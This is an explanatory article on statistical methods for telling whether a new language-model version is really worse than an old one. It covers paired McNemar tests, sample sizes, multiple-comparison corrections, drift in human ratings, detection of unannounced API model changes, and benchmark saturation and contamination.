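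Alternating between the two versions ensures that an hour of server trouble affects both. The tester should also run each version more than once, because results vary even when the model is unchanged. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, 2026) gave a small Llama model the same 25,282 questions twice, with identical commands and no deliberate randomness. The total score moved by only 0.02 percentage points, but 1.3% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Changing the hardware or the serving software raised the share of switched answers to between 2.4% and 2.8%.

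*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) tests its method by comparing two samples from repeated runs of the same model. If a procedure often finds a difference between those samples, it will also find false differences between versions.

When people judge the answers, someone else (or a short program) should remove the models' names and shuffle which answer comes first. A user could take 20 recent tasks, get an answer from each version and pick the better answer for each task. If the versions were equally good, one of them would win at least 15 of the 20 about 4% of the time, so a result of 15 to 5 is fairly good evidence of a preference, while 12 to 8 is not.

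### The paired test

Suppose an old version of a model answers 620 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 600. Two unrelated samples of 1,000 questions could easily differ by that much through luck. But both versions answered the same questions, so the tester can also see which questions they scored differently on.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
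| Old version right | 550 | 70 | 620 |
| Old version wrong | 50 | 330 | 380 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The 550 questions that both versions got right and the 330 that both got wrong provide no evidence about which is better. Only the other 120 do. If the new version is no worse or better than the old one, each of these is equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. The chance that 70 or more of them favour the old version is

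P(X ≥ 70) = [C(120, 70) + C(120, 71) + … + C(120, 120)] / 2¹²⁰ ≈ 0.041

where C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k questions out of 120. So a split this bad or worse would happen about 4% of the time without any real decline. Kübler and colleagues call this an exact one-sided McNemar test, after the statistician Quinn McNemar, who published the original version in 1947.

Someone who looked only at the two totals would miss this evidence. Treating the scores as independent gives a standard error for the difference of

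√(0.62 × 0.38 / 1,000 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 1,000) = 2.2 percentage points

A fall of 2 points is then less than one standard error, and chance alone would produce a fall at least that large about 18% of the time. The paired calculation gives a smaller standard error, √(0.12 / 1,000) or 1.1 points, because a question that is hard for both versions lowers both scores without affecting the difference.

The probability that the model is unchanged depends partly on how likely a decline was before the test, so the 4% is not that probability. The 4% applies only if the tester set out to look for a decline. A tester who would have been just as interested in an improvement should double it to about 8%.

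Failing to find a difference does not show that two versions are equal. To show that they are close enough, the tester has to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then check that the whole margin of error falls within that limit. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* also fixes such limits in advance. In the example, the 90% margin of error runs from a 0.2-point fall to a 3.8-point fall. A company that could tolerate a loss of 5 points could accept the new version, but one that could tolerate only 3 would need to test with more questions.

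The paired test can detect very small declines if it includes enough questions. Kübler and colleagues used it on models compressed to make them cheaper to run. When a small Llama model stored part of its working memory less precisely, its score fell by 0.79 points on 25,282 questions. Luck alone would produce a drop at least that large about once in 59,000 tries. The same change lowered a larger Llama model's score by 0.3 points on 20,282 questions, and luck alone would produce a drop at least that large 2.5% of the time. Few users would notice a loss of 0.3 points, so a statistically clear difference can still be unimportant.

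The simple test needs one right-or-wrong result per question. If each version has answered each question several times, the tester can instead average each version's results on each question and subtract one average from the other. A program then randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each difference and adds up the differences. It repeats this thousands of times and counts how often the total is at least as large as the original total. The same method works for marks out of ten.

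### How many questions are enough

On a 50-question test, a fall of 2 percentage points is one question, such as a drop from 31 right to 30. If the versions disagreed on seven questions, that drop would mean a 4 to 3 split against the new version. Two equally good versions would produce a split at least that bad 50% of the time by chance. With seven disagreements, only a 7 to 0 split would have a probability below 5%, so the test could detect a fall of 14 points but not one of 2.

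Even 1,000 questions are too few to detect a 2-point decline reliably. If the new version really is 2 points worse and the versions disagree on 12% of questions, the test will find the decline only a little more than half the time. For an 80% chance of finding it, the number of questions needed is roughly

N = 6.2 × p / d²

where p is the share of questions on which the versions disagree and d is the real fall, both written as fractions.

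| Real fall | Questions needed if versions disagree on 12% | If they disagree on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 7,400 | 15,500 |
| 2 points | 1,850 | 3,900 |
| 5 points | 300 | 620 |

The tester can estimate p from a small trial run. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing models, calculates the required sample size and can account for some questions being hard for both versions.

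These numbers assume that the questions are unrelated. A test with 1,000 questions might consist of 100 passages with ten questions each, and a version that misreads a passage may get all ten wrong. If the differences between the versions have a correlation of 0.5 within each passage, the test gives only as much information as 182 unrelated questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) therefore recommends calculating the margin of error from groups of related questions. Ten runs of the same question also shouldn't be counted as ten questions. Such mistakes seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

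Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing questions that rarely produce a disagreement. They ran a Llama model ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, with some randomness in its answers. On 5,604 questions, the result was the same every time. Without these, the test was little more than half as long but still included 86% to 89% of the disagreements between the original model and two compressed ones. This works well for small changes to one model but is riskier for a new version with different training, which may fail questions that the old one always got right. The score on the remaining questions no longer represents performance on the whole test.

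### Many benchmarks and many days

If a tester runs only one test, a score so low that an unchanged model would do that badly only 4% of the time is fairly strong evidence of a decline. If the tester runs 20 separate tests on an unchanged model, at least one score will be that low more than half the time. A tester who reports only that score will be reporting a decline that didn't happen.

The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 benchmarks, each probability has to fall below 0.25% instead of 5%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the lowest probability with 5%/20, the next lowest with 5%/19 and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits a search for benchmarks to examine more closely. *evalci* can apply either method,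 and includes every comparison the user ran, even those they would rather not report.

A tester who only wants to know whether a version got worse overall can combine the benchmarks into one test. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to do this. Pooling all the questions works best when a decline affects many benchmarks. When it affects only one, a better method is to take the worst result and use a simulation to estimate how bad the worst result among all the benchmarks would look by chance. The third method, devised by the statistician Ronald Fisher, combines the probabilities from the separate benchmarks and is a compromise between the other two.

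The choice of test can change the result. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled test gave a probability of 21%, but the other two gave just over 1%. Running all three tests and raising an alarm if any probability falls below 5% could produce false alarms up to 15% of the time.

A tracker that tests for a change every day at a 5% threshold will raise a false alarm about once every 20 days on average if nothing changes. Sequential methods avoid this by adding up evidence over time. One kind keeps a running score that, if nothing has changed, has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often the tester checks it.

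### Correcting human ratings that drift

Judges' standards can change even in blind tests, where the models' names are hidden, as the votes on Chatbot Arena showed. A company that asked users every month whether its chatbot's answers were acceptable could therefore see its ratings fall without having changed the chatbot.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* also tests the remedy of keeping some unchanged models in the evaluation as references. Suppose users reject 20% of a product's answers in January and 27% in June. If the rejection rate for the reference models' answers rises by 6 points over the same months, only 1 point of the product's 7-point rise needs another explanation.

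Chen, Zheng and Zhu tried this on 18 unchanged models with at least 10,000 votes each. For each model, they measured how much harsher votes became each month on pairs that did not include it, and subtracted that from the votes on pairs that did. Before the correction, rejections rose by an average of 1.40 percentage points a month, and 17 of the 18 models appeared to be getting significantly worse. After the correction, the average rise was 0.19 points a month. Three models still had a significant upward trend, and one had a downward trend.

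The test shows that the correction removes most of a false decline, but not how well it would preserve a real one, because none of the 18 models had changed. A tester could check this by secretly replacing some of a product's answers with those of a weaker model and seeing whether the corrected ratings fall by the right amount.

The correction also assumes that the product and the references face similar changes. If a product's users start asking for whole programs while the reference models continue to get simple questions, the product will seem to decline. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, show that such changes in what people ask can matter. They trained small models on real prompts from different periods. On later prompts, one model trained only on older data lost 53% of its comparisons with a model whose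 training included newer data, and won about 30%. (Their summary calls an average loss rate of 73%, across changes in time, place and type of user, a "performance drop", but it means that the models lost 73% of comparisons, not 73% of their ability.)

Saving the answers as well as the prompts lets a user check whether their own standards have changed. They can mix ten answers from last year with ten new ones, hide the dates and mark all twenty. If last year's answers get lower marks than they did then, the user's standards have risen. The higher standard may be reasonable, so a company should also look at ratings that haven't been adjusted for it, which show whether customers are satisfied now.

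### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A company or hosting service can replace a model without changing its name. To detect this, researchers send the same prompts at different times and compare the whole range of answers, because even an unchanged model's answers vary. *You've Changed* (2025) did this by measuring linguistic features of the text. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) checks hosted models against a trusted copy, which is possible if the weights are public. For each prompt, the test takes one answer from the hosted model and several from the copy, then ranks the hosted answer among them. If the models are the same, every rank should be about equally common over many prompts.

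Tests that use long answers cost too much to run every hour. One project that ran benchmarks on five models four times a day, at a cost of $5 a day, stopped after 40 days. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method for services that also return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", requests one token and records these probabilities. They vary slightly with server load, so the tester compares averages over many requests. At the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, hourly checks would cost 14 cents a year.

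They monitored 189 models on various hosting services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. They found none in 19 OpenAI models. At the average rate for all services, they would have expected about six, so OpenAI's API was probably more stable than most. But they flagged only large shifts and could have missed smaller changes. They asked four hosting companies about the suspected changes; two declined to give details and two did not reply.

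*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses only the text of a model's answers. The researchers developed it because only 23% of the models they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many providers, returned the probabilities required for other tests. At the lowest randomness setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time. For some prompts, however, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the model's weights can break the tie, so that only one appears.

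The researchers find five such prompts and send each one three times a day. If both tokens are equally likely, all three answers to a prompt will match a quarter of the time, but this will happen for all five prompts on the same day only about once in a thousand days. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 monitored models showed a lasting change. One hosting company's public changelog confirmed the clearest case, in which requests for a Mistral model had started going to an entirely different model.

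The website Stability Arena publishes the results of regular checks of this general kind. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the system behind it, which sends 800 short requests at a time, usually every few hours. In controlled trials, the system detected a new model, a new version, compression and new serving software at the next check, but it needed 18 checks to detect a small change in the randomness setting. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

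All these methods detect a difference without showing whether answers got better or worse. Parasail's customers, for example, may have seen no change in quality. Some services vary so much that every check seems to find a new change. This happened with the Kimi K2 model at the hosting company DeepInfra, while the same model from its developer, Moonshot, appeared completely stable. The trackers monitor APIs, so they can miss changes to an app's system prompt or harness, such as Claude Code's 2026 caching bug.

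A test can also miss a change by measuring the wrong behaviour. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in June and August, under a model name whose weights Anthropic says it does not change. With reasoning switched off, the order of the answer options had about half as much influence in August, though the sample was too small to measure this precisely. The effect of asking whether the model opposed an action, instead of whether it approved, stayed the same to three decimal places, so a test of that effect alone would have found no change. At low effort, the model's written reasoning shrank from 279 characters to none.

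Once a tracker raises an alarm, the paired test can show whether the change did any harm, provided somebody saved earlier results. Marginlab's daily test of Claude Code measures success at programming directly, but its maker wrote on the forum Hacker News that the daily margins of error were too wide to be very useful and that weekly totals were more sensitive. Running the 50 daily tasks through the API would cost $100 to $150. A co-author of SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks at least five times a day, which would cost $3,000 or more a day at the same rate.

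### Benchmarks that wear out

A benchmark can't distinguish versions that answer nearly every question correctly. The programming test HumanEval had reached this point by 2025. Epoch AI notes that even OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 99% on it. The last few points may also depend on faulty questions.

When a benchmark becomes too easy, testers usually move to a harder one. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety describes replacing SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in one programming language, with SWE-Bench Pro, which has 731 public tasks in four. A new version that scores 60% on the harder test isn't necessarily worse than an earlier one that scored 80% on the easier test. To compare them, the tester has to run the earlier version on the harder test too.

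A benchmark can also leak into the training data, so that a model repeats answers from that data instead of solving the problems. The best check uses new questions, written after the developers finished collecting data for the newer model. The new questions may be harder or easier than the public ones, so both versions should answer both sets.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions |
|---|---|---|
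| Old version | 70% | 65% |
| New version | 82% | 68% |
| Gain | 12 points | 3 points |

In this invented example, the new version gains four times as much on the public questions as on the fresh ones, so memorization may account for much of the improvement. The new version could also be better at the kind of problem in the public set, so the fresh questions should cover the same material. Once a tester publishes the fresh questions, or sends them to a company that trains on users' conversations, a later model may have been trained on them.

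Replacing tests creates another difficulty, since an old model may fail everything on the new test while a new model gets everything right on the old one. Indices such as Epoch AI's link the tests through models that have taken several of them. The usual approach gives each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D, and estimates both from all the scores together. In a simple version, the expected score is

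1 / (1 + e^(−(C − D)))

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy test and a middle model scores 88%. The formula puts the middle model 2 units ahead. On a hard test, the middle model scores 12% and a new model scores 50%, a gap of another 2 units. The new model is therefore 4 units ahead of the old one, although each scored 50% on the only test that was informative about it.

The calculation depends on the middle model's scores being accurate. If that model had seen the easy test during training, it would seem further ahead of the old model than it is, and so would every later model linked through it. Using a single number also assumes that models improve at most things together. A version that gets better at mathematics and worse at writing could rise on an index made mostly of technical tests, and a novelist who relied on the index would choose the version that is worse at writing.

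### Equal scores and unequal usefulness

Two versions can have the same score and still differ in value to users. If the 120 disagreements in the paired example had split 60 to 60, the totals would be equal, but the new version would fail 60 questions that the old one got right. Those failures would be like the negative flips that Sheng and Lu found.

Versions can also differ on tasks that both pass. SWE-bench marks a program change as correct if it passes automated tests, but the people who maintain the software may still reject it. METR (2026) asked maintainers to review changes that five models had made to solve 95 SWE-bench tasks, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers rejected many of the changes that had passed the tests. Reviewers also reject some human work, so METR adjusted for how they judged the human solutions to the same tasks.

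Suppose two versions each pass 60 of 100 benchmark tasks, but maintainers would accept 50 of the first version's solutions and only 30 of the second's. They would tie on the benchmark, but a programmer using the second version would have to redo 20 more solutions. Cost and speed can matter just as much. If both versions had 50 acceptable solutions but one took ten minutes per task and the other took one minute, most people would prefer the faster version.

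A test of usefulness has to measure what the user wants from the work. A programmer might measure the time until a colleague approves a change, including time spent on corrections, while a teacher might count how many pupils can solve a similar problem the next day. Randomly assigning real tasks to the two versions, and recording these outcomes with a clock or a reviewer who doesn't know which version was used, gives a fair comparison for that user. This takes longer than running a benchmark, and the result may not apply to people who do different work.
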